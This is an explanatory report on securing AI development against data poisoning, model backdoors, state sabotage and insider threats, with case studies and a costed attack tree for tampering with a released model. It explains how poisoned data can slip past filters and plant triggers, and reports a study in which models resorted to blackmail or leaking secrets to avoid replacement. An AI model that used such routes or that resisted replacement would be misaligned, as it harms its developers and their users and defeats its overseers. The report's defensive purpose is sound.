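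Post-training data mostly comes from private sources. An insider can study the filters and write examples that pass them, and developers may vet this data less carefully because they associate poisoning with the open web. Some post-training data comes from users, so a group of outsiders could in principle shift a model's behaviour by giving good ratings to bad answers. Two recent experiments suggest that a reviewer might notice little of this tampering. In the first, Phantom Transfer, a language model given an exact description of the attack still failed to pick out the poisoned examples. In the second, a model generalised from its training data to a trigger and a harmful behaviour that had never appeared in it.

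An attacker who directly alters a model's weights is more likely to be caught. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training and record its loss, a measure of its prediction errors, at each one, so random damage shows up as a jump in the loss. Replacing the model with a poisoned version trained elsewhere is more dangerous, because the substitute can perform just as well as the original. An attacker might also plant bugs in the training system to slow the developer's research, and engineers could easily mistake these for ordinary faults. Banerjee and Aarne leave such attacks out of their analysis but find them quite plausible in an arms race.

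### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that poisoning became less practical as models grew. An earlier experiment had given the attacker 0.1 per cent of the training data, which is a huge amount of text when the collection is huge. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

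The team trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Every size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using compute efficiently, and the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to respond to a trigger phrase with gibberish to each training set. It trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

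The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 means the text has noticeably degraded, and after the trigger the rise was more than 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest model was just as vulnerable as the smallest, although it had seen over 20 times more clean text. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent of the training data, an attacker would have had to supply 260 million tokens for the largest model, about 600 times as many.

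Further experiments on existing models gave similar results. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, how well a backdoor that switched its output from English to German worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, but hardly at all on their share of the data. The team also tested backdoors in fine-tuning, a later and much shorter round of training, on Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The trigger made these models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

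None of this shows that 250 documents could give a frontier model a sophisticated backdoor. A model only has to break down to produce gibberish, but to put one subtle flaw into otherwise good code, it would have to learn when to act and how to keep the rest of its work convincing. Souly and colleagues did not test whether teaching this takes more examples, or whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic post-training. Further clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and earlier studies of persistence are inconclusive.

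*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that frontier models are much larger than any in the study. It concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex data-stealing backdoor in such a model. The fine-tuning experiments come closest to a realistic harm, but an attacker would normally need access to private data to carry out that kind of attack. A developer can safely conclude that collecting more data will not dilute the poison enough to protect the model.

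### Catching poisoned data

Banerjee and Aarne recommend four defences: infrastructure security, data auditing, model auditing and AI control. Data auditing is meant to catch poisoned documents before training. If a filter catches a share *t* of them and the attack needs 250 to get through, the attacker has to plant about 250/(1 − *t*), which is 25,000 documents if the filter catches 99 per cent and 250,000 if it catches 99.9 per cent. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even 250,000 documents would be only about 0.0003 per cent of a 100-trillion-token training set.

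The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment, which nobody has shown. Planting 250,000 documents would also take some organisation, though a state could manage it. But an attacker who knows how the filter works could succeed with far fewer by writing documents that the filter rarely catches.

The data filter also needs protection. A developer can divide the work so that no single team knows the whole process, and it can plant known bad samples to check that the filter still catches them. But people who see only part of the process may build worse filters. Filters also discard good data. Wrongly rejecting 1 per cent of clean text would remove about a trillion tokens from a dataset of 100 trillion.

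### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

If poisoned data gets through, the next chance to catch it is in the model itself. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to work on this problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's final results and calls backdoors "Trojans".

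The competing teams developed two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has similar models for comparison, but the traces of a backdoor are too faint in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computing, but it was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the test models grew larger.

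The programme also found "natural trojans". A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut like a planted trigger. Detecting one reveals a real weakness but doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model. Detectors built for images often failed on text, and adapting them took a lot of work. No team found a removal method that preserved the model's normal performance and made it certain that the backdoor was gone.

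Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, where the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The programme had less time to study these models because it could start only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023. Its teams also faced a harder problem than a developer does, because they had to judge a finished model without seeing how it was trained, as many buyers must. A developer has the training data and checkpoints, and can look for the point at which something changed.

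For this reason it makes sense to test every checkpoint, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend. They think examining a model's weights can often reveal backdoors that questioning the model misses. Given TrojAI's experience with large models, though, a developer should treat a clean audit as weak evidence.

AI control assumes that the audit may have missed something. The developer or its customer limits the model to narrow tasks, runs it in an isolated environment, logs what it does and inspects its intermediate reasoning before letting it act. If the model misbehaves, they can withdraw it. These limits make the model less useful, and a monitor may still miss a coding flaw that a human reviewer would also miss. Banerjee and Aarne call control the least developed of their four defences.

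Infrastructure security keeps attackers away from the data and the model. It can be very expensive, and how much a developer needs depends largely on whether states will try to interfere.

### Would states sabotage a rival's AI?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which summarises the paper, a state that built such a system and kept control of it could undermine its rivals' security, while a state that lost control could endanger everyone. Rivals would be in danger either way, so they would have reason to stop the project. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine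 of mutual assured destruction. The measures escalate from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, and the milder ones serve as warnings that worse may follow.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to several critics of the idea, including Wildeford, who rejects it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. By its account, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one state could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart, and that governments would have the foresight to take aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI did all the research, and that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. Their reply is persuasive about preparation, but deciding to carry out an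 attack is much harder than preparing one.

Other critics question whether the threat would stop anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival sabotage it, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow such a state down, because it would have to spend money on protection instead of research. David Abecassis objects that the final stage might take only days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* says that the threat can work only if there is a level of progress that rivals can detect, and if interrupting it would prevent smarter-than-human AI.

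A developer also has to consider how its own security would affect this standoff. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the threat works only if projects are secure enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage one another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became very hard to sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves advise against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

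A company can hardly follow that advice on its own, because a gap that lets a foreign intelligence service slow down a training run may also let it plant a backdoor, and criminals could find the same gap. How visible AI projects should be to rivals is a matter for governments to negotiate. To plan its defenses, a developer only needs to accept that some state may try to sabotage it. Most of the objections don't refute that claim, though the evidence for it is still limited. Banerjee and Aarne thought state sabotage was unlikely given what AI could do when they wrote, but plausible once AI becomes central to weapons, and they recommend preparing early.

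### What the SL5 standard asks for

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard of March 2026 describes what full preparation against the most capable states would involve. Unlike RAND's original scale, it covers tampering and loss of service as well as theft. This first version includes only measures that take years to arrange, such as special buildings and chips.

Under the draft, development takes place on a network with no outside connection. The most important models on that network are kept in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed can run. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so copying the weights would take impractically long even if nobody noticed. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and nobody may be alone in the protected rooms. The chips must verify their own software and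 keep data hidden from the computers that house them. Chips on sale when the draft appeared did not fully meet these requirements. Manufacturers must design these features in from the start, so developers need to approach them years ahead.

The developer holds all outside data in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people review what the screening flags. The developer also records which version of the screening program checked each item, so it can recheck items when detection improves. The SL5 Task Force admits that even the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. The cap on outgoing data doesn't stop poisoned documents, because they are incoming and very small. A developer that met the whole standard could therefore still train on poisoned data.

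This protection would slow researchers down. They could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because every program would first have to be tested and signed. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, since large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted drives. The draft suggests, speculatively, that sites could use these drives to synchronise their work once a day. To reduce the slowdown, it lets AI systems run research experiments without full human review in confined environments outside the enclaves. It does not estimate the overall slowdown, but a developer could do so by trying the rules on a single team.

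A company that accepts this cost may fall behind competitors that don't. Gekker and colleagues point out that each extra layer of security costs much more than the last, while society gets much of the benefit. They also argue that SL5 requires things only a government can provide, such as counter-intelligence support against state infiltration. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to prepare the slow parts now, so that they could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

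### Records, signatures and clean copies

A developer well short of SL5 can still keep a model's history in a form that an attacker cannot rewrite undetected. The first step is to record data provenance, meaning where each piece of training data came from. For web pages, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the URL and collection time. For model-generated text, the developer should record which model produced it, because one model can pick up a hidden trait from another's output even when the text has nothing to do with that trait. This happens only if both models derive from the same base model. The record should also include every filter and edit. If somebody later reports a poisoned source, staff can find out which models were trained on it. Provenance does not help with a source that nobody suspects, and records for purchased data are only as reliable as the supplier.

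Signed builds protect the model after training. A program computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in the file changes, and authorised staff sign it with a cryptographic key. Servers check the hash before they load the model and at intervals afterwards. This is the main defence against a swapped model, and it should also cover the model's standing instructions and serving software. The checks add little overhead, but Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to approve each deployment, which slows urgent repairs. A signature shows only that nobody has changed the model since it was signed, so it would not reveal a backdoor introduced earlier through the training data.

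An intruder who can edit the logs can hide a forged approval. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. Write-once drives give further protection. Someone outside the training team has to hold a copy and check it, because a person who controlled the whole system could otherwise rebuild the chain from the beginning. Checking takes staff time, and the log only covers actions it was set up to record.

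A developer that keeps clean versions of a model can go back to one from before the attack. Ideally it would save the weights, data and settings at every step of training, but Banerjee and Aarne expect that to create major storage problems. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, so saving them at each of 100,000 steps would require 200 petabytes. Saving every thousandth step would cut this to 200 terabytes, but a rollback could then lose up to 1,000 extra steps of work.

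The developer also needs to know when the attack began. If the poisoned documents were in the first week's training data, every later checkpoint is suspect and the only clean version may be last year's model. It is worth keeping an older model ready to serve, on storage that the current team's passwords do not unlock. This requires maintaining the old software, and customers would get worse answers while the older model was in use.

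Independent rebuilds check whether the recorded process produced the finished product. Two teams can separately build serving software from the same source code and compare the results, provided the build process is repeatable. Training is harder to repeat because two runs can end with different weights even when no one has tampered with either. Banerjee and Aarne call for research on training runs that an auditor could reproduce exactly.

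If a training run can be reproduced exactly, an auditor could repeat the stretch between two checkpoints and check whether it ends at the recorded weights. If a run has 100 equal stretches and somebody has tampered with one, repeating five at random gives a 5 per cent chance of finding it and uses about 5 per cent of the original compute. Choosing stretches with unusual loss or training speed may improve that chance. But an exact rebuild uses the same data as the original, so it will also reproduce any backdoor that came from poisoned documents.

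## Preparing for insiders who are recruited, pressured or planted

Even if a developer signs every build and logs every change, employees still have to do the building and signing. An attacker who controls one of them doesn't need to break in, and the logs will show an authorised employee doing what looks like ordinary work.

### How an employee becomes a danger

An outsider can recruit an employee with money or by appealing to a cause or a country. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he received hundreds of thousands of dollars for private data on accounts linked to the kingdom's critics, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. AI companies now train their staff to expect such approaches. In one of OpenAI's training scenarios, a stranger who always brings a child to the playground makes small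 talk with an employee about work and turns out to be a spy. The company also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited or pressured the cleaners.

Coercion exploits a person's relatives abroad, debts or secrets. The engineer in the invented case at the start, whose parents lived in the ministry's country, was under this kind of pressure even though the officer asked politely. Romance can be used to recruit or to coerce, and some of OpenAI's training covers agents who use it to get close to a target.

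Some insiders are already hostile when they are hired. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that sells security training, hired a software engineer who had passed four video interviews and a background check. He was a North Korean using a stolen American identity, and KnowBe4's security software detected him loading malware onto his new laptop.

An aggrieved employee may do harm without an outsider's involvement. A careless employee reuses a password or lends out a login. A senior employee can tell a junior colleague to skip a security control, and the colleague will probably obey.

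A company that notices something odd rarely knows at first whether an insider has been recruited, pressured or planted, and the right response depends on which it is. For example, firing an engineer whose parents are being threatened removes the victim but leaves the coercer free to target another engineer.

### The critical path and what spies have said

*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), an article by Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, tries to explain how trusted employees turn hostile. The path it describes begins with personal predispositions, such as a record of breaking rules, poor social skills, a psychiatric problem or risky associates. Stressors such as a divorce, a debt or a missed promotion then act on these predispositions. The person starts to show visible concerning behaviour, such as quarrels,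 unexplained travel or downloads unrelated to the job. In the last step before the hostile act, managers ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly or punish it in a way that makes the person angrier.

Suppose an engineer who has always cut corners loses a promotion in the month his marriage ends. He starts picking fights in code reviews and copying files from another team's project. His manager needs him for a launch and says nothing, then fires him in front of the team while his passwords still work. Somebody could have intervened at several points, and the company had the most control over how it fired him.

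The model's weakness is that it is based on past cases of people who did harm. Many employees with debts and bad tempers never hurt anyone, and studying offenders alone can't show how many. The model works better as a guide to who may need help than as a way to identify traitors, because insider betrayal is so rare that a screen for it will mostly flag innocent people.

Two-thirds of the Americans who began spying after 1990 volunteered rather than being recruited, and about 80 per cent received no payment, according to Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study written for the US Defense Department. Divided loyalties were a more common motive than among earlier spies. In Project Slammer, an earlier study in which US intelligence agencies interviewed spies in prison, many subjects thought of themselves as special people whose employers had undervalued them, and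 didn't believe they had done anything very wrong.

These studies cover spies who were caught, mostly in government, so they may miss the more careful ones. Coercion rarely appears in them, perhaps because it is rare or because frightened employees stay quiet. Still, if most spies volunteer, a developer that trains its staff only to resist approaches from strangers has addressed the smaller part of the problem.

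### Fourteen thousand pages from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI supercomputers. Google already had many of the safeguards a security consultant would recommend. It logged file transfers, limited sensitive documents to staff who needed them, and raised an alert when an employee's badge and network login were used in different places, according to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024). Ding could still read the documents because his job required them. From May 2022 he copied material into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those to a personal account. Google's monitoring didn't detect this at the time.

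According to The Wire China, a recruiter in China first contacted Ding in August 2020 and later put him in touch with six companies, with little result. Then a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer. When its chairman asked about Google's internal library, Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that his own knowledge would no longer be confidential once he had left. RAND's experts had the same difficulty with research insights, which people carry in their heads.

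In early December 2023 Google noticed Ding uploading another 66 files. Some held information about employees, so its investigators suspected that he meant to poach colleagues. On 8 December one of them questioned Ding, who was in China, by video. Ding said that he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. By then Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages, and he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer later that month, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

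Google found out on 29 December, after a tip that Ding had presented himself as the head of his own company at an investor conference in Beijing. Google locked his laptop and searched his network history, where it found the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance while Ding was in China.

Monitoring caught 66 files, and a tip led to the rest. Google had no rule requiring a search of a person's whole history after one suspicious upload. On 8 December the investigator accepted the suspect's word, although the logs that Google searched on 29 December already existed.

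Ding's case also shows how hard it is to prove that an insider worked for a state. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The theft convictions stood. Chhabria called the thefts a "systematic, brazen effort" and on 1 September sentenced him to just under a year in prison, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

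His lawyers said he had taken personal notes to help him remember his work. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anybody, although the Journal later wrote that he had given them to China. The critical path model fits his case loosely at best. The rejections may have hurt him, but he seems to have been driven more by ambition than by crisis, and only the company's mishandled response matches the model well.

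### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in a San Francisco conference room. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television's USB port. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineering lead who had worked at OpenAI for just over a year.

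Prosecutors allege he used a productivity tool to find out where the leadership met. They also say a chatbot account associated with his wife contained questions about building, hiding and encrypting a recorder. OpenAI called the device sophisticated, but the complaint describes a model that sells for $24 on Amazon. OpenAI recovered no files from the device's memory card.

Alfozan is charged only with intercepting, or trying to intercept, private conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and his first lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character". In October the government argued that he was a danger to national security. *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, by Metz and Mekelburg, reports that the government said a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project. The Saudi consulate offered to pay his whole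 bond, and the judge kept him in jail.

By late November, however, prosecutors had told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 24 November the judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer, as Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reported. The two statements seem to conflict, though an engineer can have secret material on a computer without having stolen it. The trial is due to start on 20 January, and the defence plans to ask for a delay.

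Nobody has established that a foreign government directed any of this. Someone who acted alone, or who is innocent, could also know powerful people in their home country and get help from their consulate after an arrest.

Somebody found the recorder in a room that only executives and their assistants could book, but the booking rule didn't physically keep anyone else out, and the room had no camera. OpenAI then installed one, which filmed Alfozan checking behind the television, according to the FBI's account in The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. Staff later found a similar device in a bag he had left in another room, along with his wallet. Watching the room before confronting anyone produced some of the strongest evidence in the case. Two inexpensive controls were missing: a door that opens only for people allowed in, and regular sweeps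 of rooms where executives talk.

A consultant told the Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". His firm sells threat assessments, and he offered no evidence for the number.

### Grok, ByteDance and a contractor's access

Early on 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok. Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked it about baseball or software. Users noticed within hours. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its review process, but did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

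xAI had warning in February, when an employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company said then that nobody had approved that change either. A single person could bypass xAI's review, and this happened twice in three months, so the review was closer to a custom than an enforced control.

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with a research team's training runs. It denied rumours that the damage had affected 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, and later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. By ByteDance's account, an intern could disrupt his colleagues' training jobs. He should have been able to change only his own jobs, and changes to anything shared should have required someone else's approval.

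In April 2026, outsiders reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, and they would have looked like legitimate users to Anthropic. A restriction on who may use a model depends on how well each contractor guards its access. A developer can tie access to named people and registered devices, which makes a borrowed login much less useful, and can require contractors to report a lost login within hours. Small contractors may find these terms hard to meet.

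### Limiting what one person can do

Narrow access is the simplest protection because it works whatever the insider's motive. As an example with invented figures, suppose 200 people can change a model's standing instructions, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of misusing this access in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. With 20 people it is about 2 per cent. Access tends to grow as people change teams and keep their old permissions, so a developer should make permissions expire unless a manager renews them. This annoys researchers, who lose an afternoon whenever a permission lapses mid-experiment. Limiting access also would not stop somebody like Ding, whose job required the files he took.

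The value of two-person approval depends almost entirely on whether the second person reads the request. If reviewers approve half of all requests unread, a 2 per cent risk falls only to 1 per cent. The system should assign the reviewer, since an insider who can choose will pick a friend or somebody in a hurry. A developer can test reviewers by occasionally sending them a change that is deliberately wrong but harmless. Urgent repairs need an exception. For example, one engineer could be allowed to make a change alone, with the system reversing it after an hour unless a colleague confirms it.

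Separation of duties divides a process between people with different managers. One person writes a change to the training data, another approves it, and neither can edit the log. This stops two friends on the same team from approving each other's work for years. It also slows work and adds handovers, and a small developer may not have enough people to do this.

Executives are the hardest insiders to limit because they can overrule or replace reviewers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the head of an AI project could have a secret loyalty trained into its models. A developer can explicitly apply its approval rules to the chief executive and send alerts about overrides to a board member or an outside auditor who doesn't report to management. It can also promise in writing that engineers who refuse to skip a control will not be penalized. These checks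 weaken if board members depend for their seats on the executive they are meant to check, and an owner who controls the board can abolish them, after which only outside auditors or the law can help.

Some researchers propose treating AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, as insiders too. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers email accounts and access to sensitive information at simulated companies. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The researchers designed the scenarios to leave few other options, so the results don't show how often this would happen in real work. Narrow permissions, logs and second approvals also work well for agents. Vetting and the critical path don't, because a model has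 no career history or personal stressors, such as a divorce, to examine. Two copies of one model shouldn't count as two approvers for a change, since whatever misled or corrupted the first has probably affected the second.

### Vetting, contact reports and help

Vetting checks applicants' identity, work history, creditors and other interests. It is most useful against people an outsider has planted and less useful against the larger number who turn later, so developers should repeat it when someone moves into a sensitive role. Developers should also find referees' contact details themselves. Prosecutors say that when Ding applied to a Chinese start-up programme, he listed a Google vice-president as a referee with an email address he had set up himself, and downloaded a voice changer the day before the referee was due to take a call.

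Staff in sensitive roles should also declare outside jobs and investments. Dishonest staff will leave things out, as Ding did with his two Chinese companies, but a false declaration lets the company act without having to prove theft. A developer might also occasionally search company registers and conference programmes for the names of the few dozen people with access to the weights. Searching for everyone's names would be intrusive and produce mostly irrelevant results.

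Under contact reporting, employees tell the security team when a stranger shows unusual interest in their work. An employee who wants the stranger's offer won't report it, but the reports still help because honest employees get approached too. Five harmless-sounding conversations with the same "recruiter" can reveal a campaign that no single employee could see. The rule has to be narrow, because if it covers every chat at a conference, people will stop reporting or will report so much that nobody reads the reports.

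Helping employees in trouble may be the cheapest measure. A developer can offer emergency loans, legal advice and counselling, as well as visa help and a government contact for employees whose families are under threat abroad. The security team may have to temporarily suspend the access of someone who reports pressure, but that person's pay and promotion prospects should not change, or the next employee will keep quiet. Some people will exaggerate their troubles to get a loan, and the company cannot protect an employee's parents in a hostile state. But an engineer who believes the company will help can report the pressure instead of giving in, and the coercer then loses the secrecy they rely on.

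### Limits on hiring foreign nationals

Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a security weakness and allege that some of them share secrets with Beijing. The concern has some basis. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and a government can pressure relatives within its reach. Herbig also found that Americans who began spying after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to have foreign ties.

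However, a ban would greatly reduce the talent a developer could hire. According to the research group MacroPolo, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than the 37 per cent who had earned it in the United States. Turning such people away would send many of them to foreign rivals. American law also generally forbids employers to reject permanent residents for not being citizens, unless another law or a government contract requires it.

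A ban would also miss many of the people it is aimed at. Ding and Alfozan were permanent residents, and Alfozan's lawyers said he was about to become a citizen. Abouammo was already a citizen. A recruiter who knew about the ban would look for citizens, who can also have debts, grievances and relatives abroad.

Suspecting employees because of their foreign ties also does harm. The first Trump administration's China Initiative led to a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022. An engineer who expects to be treated as a suspect is less likely to report that an official has visited his parents. A developer does better to tie restrictions to the role, so that anyone who can copy the weights or change a release faces the same vetting and the same two-person rule. Questions about foreign ties should lead to an offer of protection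 as well as a decision about access. Some government work will still require citizens, and the developer can staff it separately. This approach accepts some extra risk from states that can threaten employees' families, and I don't expect officials who favour a ban to find it sufficient.

### Dissent is not hostile influence

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google offered to support it in court. A crude insider-risk programme might have flagged them all, because disgruntlement is a warning sign in the critical-path model of insider risk. These employees were criticising policy, and some were perhaps at odds with their managers.

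Hostile influence differs from dissent in that the person secretly serves an outsider or uses their access for something outside the job. An employee who argues in a meeting against a military contract is dissenting. If a foreign ministry secretly pays him to make the same argument, the company should investigate the payment but still answer the argument, which may be right. A foreign state may also amplify employees' sincere complaints, which doesn't make those employees its agents.

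Whistleblowing is harder to distinguish from theft, because a whistleblower may also copy confidential files secretly. The files' destination matters most. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of large frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, and it requires those developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The security team shouldn't run that channel or try to find out who uses it. When a suspicious download may be part of a report to a regulator, a lawyer outside the security team should decide what investigators may look at. A thief could claim to be a whistleblower to gain time, so the company can preserve the logs and suspend access to the files while the lawyer decides.

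Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten departing employees with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after journalists exposed them. Staff who see colleagues treated this way learn that speaking up is dangerous, and they will probably hesitate to report security concerns too, such as a teammate's badge being used while he is abroad. Tips can reveal what investigators miss. Google learned about Ding's company from one after its own investigator had closed the case.

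## Writing the scenarios: attack trees, assumption checks and premortems

Threats, tampering and recruited staff can combine in more ways than any company could rehearse, so planners have to pick a few sequences of events and write them down. Four methods help them choose. An attack tree starts from what an attacker wants, an assumption check from what the company takes for granted, a premortem from an imagined failure, and a scenario grid from the state of the outside world.

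The example from here on is Larkfield, an invented developer with 3,000 staff. In six months it is due to supply a model to its home country's interior ministry, which will use it to summarise case files and write software for the passport system. The contract bans mass surveillance. A third of Larkfield's computing is in a data centre abroad, rented from a local operator. Larkfield uses the site to serve customers in the region and to do some of the model's post-training. An outside supplier writes many of the training examples. Larkfield's rules require two engineers to approve every release.

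### An attack tree for the ministry's model

An attack tree is a diagram that splits an attacker's goal into the steps that would achieve it. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains how to draw one. The planner starts a separate tree for each goal, writes the goal at the top, lists every way of reaching it underneath, and then breaks each of those down in turn. The attacker needs only one of the options at an "or" branch but all of them at an "and" branch. The planner then gives the tree to somebody else, who adds whatever is missing, and they may repeat this for months.

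Suppose the goal is to get the ministry to run a model that the attacker has altered. Larkfield's tree might look like this, with invented costs:

- The ministry runs an altered model (**or**)
  - Through the training data, $650,000 (**and**)
    - Write doctored examples that pass the filters: $500,000
    - Get them into the data: pay somebody at the supplier, $150,000, **or** hack the supplier, $400,000
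  - Through the release system, $400,000 (**and**)
    - Prepare altered weights: $300,000
    - Get a release engineer's access: bribe or threaten an engineer, $100,000, **or** hack an account, $250,000
    - Get a second approval: choose a colleague who signs without reading, $0, **or** recruit a reviewer, $300,000
  - Through the data centre abroad, $820,000 (**and**)
    - Prepare altered weights: $300,000
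    - Reach the servers: get the local government to order the operator to open them, $20,000, **or** bribe a technician, $80,000
    - Defeat the hash check when the model comes home: $500,000

An "and" branch costs the sum of its steps, and an "or" branch costs as much as its cheapest option. The cheapest attack here is the one through the release system, at $400,000. If Larkfield's software assigned the reviewer, the attacker could no longer choose a careless one and would have to recruit whoever was assigned, which would raise the cost of that attack to $700,000. But the attacker could switch to the training data, so the measure would raise the cost of the cheapest attack only to $650,000. In a similar example from Schneier, a raise for the person who knows a safe's combination might increase the price of a bribe from $20,000 to $80,000, but the cheapest attack then costs $60,000, presumably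 because the thief hires thugs instead.

The costs also depend on who is attacking. A release engineer with a grudge already has the access that an outsider would have to buy. Schneier recommends checking the branches against each attacker's skill, money, access and attitude to risk. Organised criminals may risk prison, for example, while bored graduate students seldom resort to bribery. A foreign intelligence service could afford all three attacks on Larkfield but might avoid the data centre, because an order to the operator would leave witnesses.

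Attack trees are useful for showing people that they are worrying about the wrong weakness. Users of the email encryption program PGP used to argue about how long their keys should be, but Schneier's tree showed that an attacker would find it much easier to record what they typed than to break the encryption. Larkfield's engineers might similarly be proud of their hash check while approving releases without reading them.

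An attack tree covers only the goals somebody thought of. It ends when the attacker succeeds, so it leaves out what the ministry does after it finds the fault. The finished diagram would also help an attacker, so Larkfield should restrict who can see it.

### The assumptions that hold up the plan

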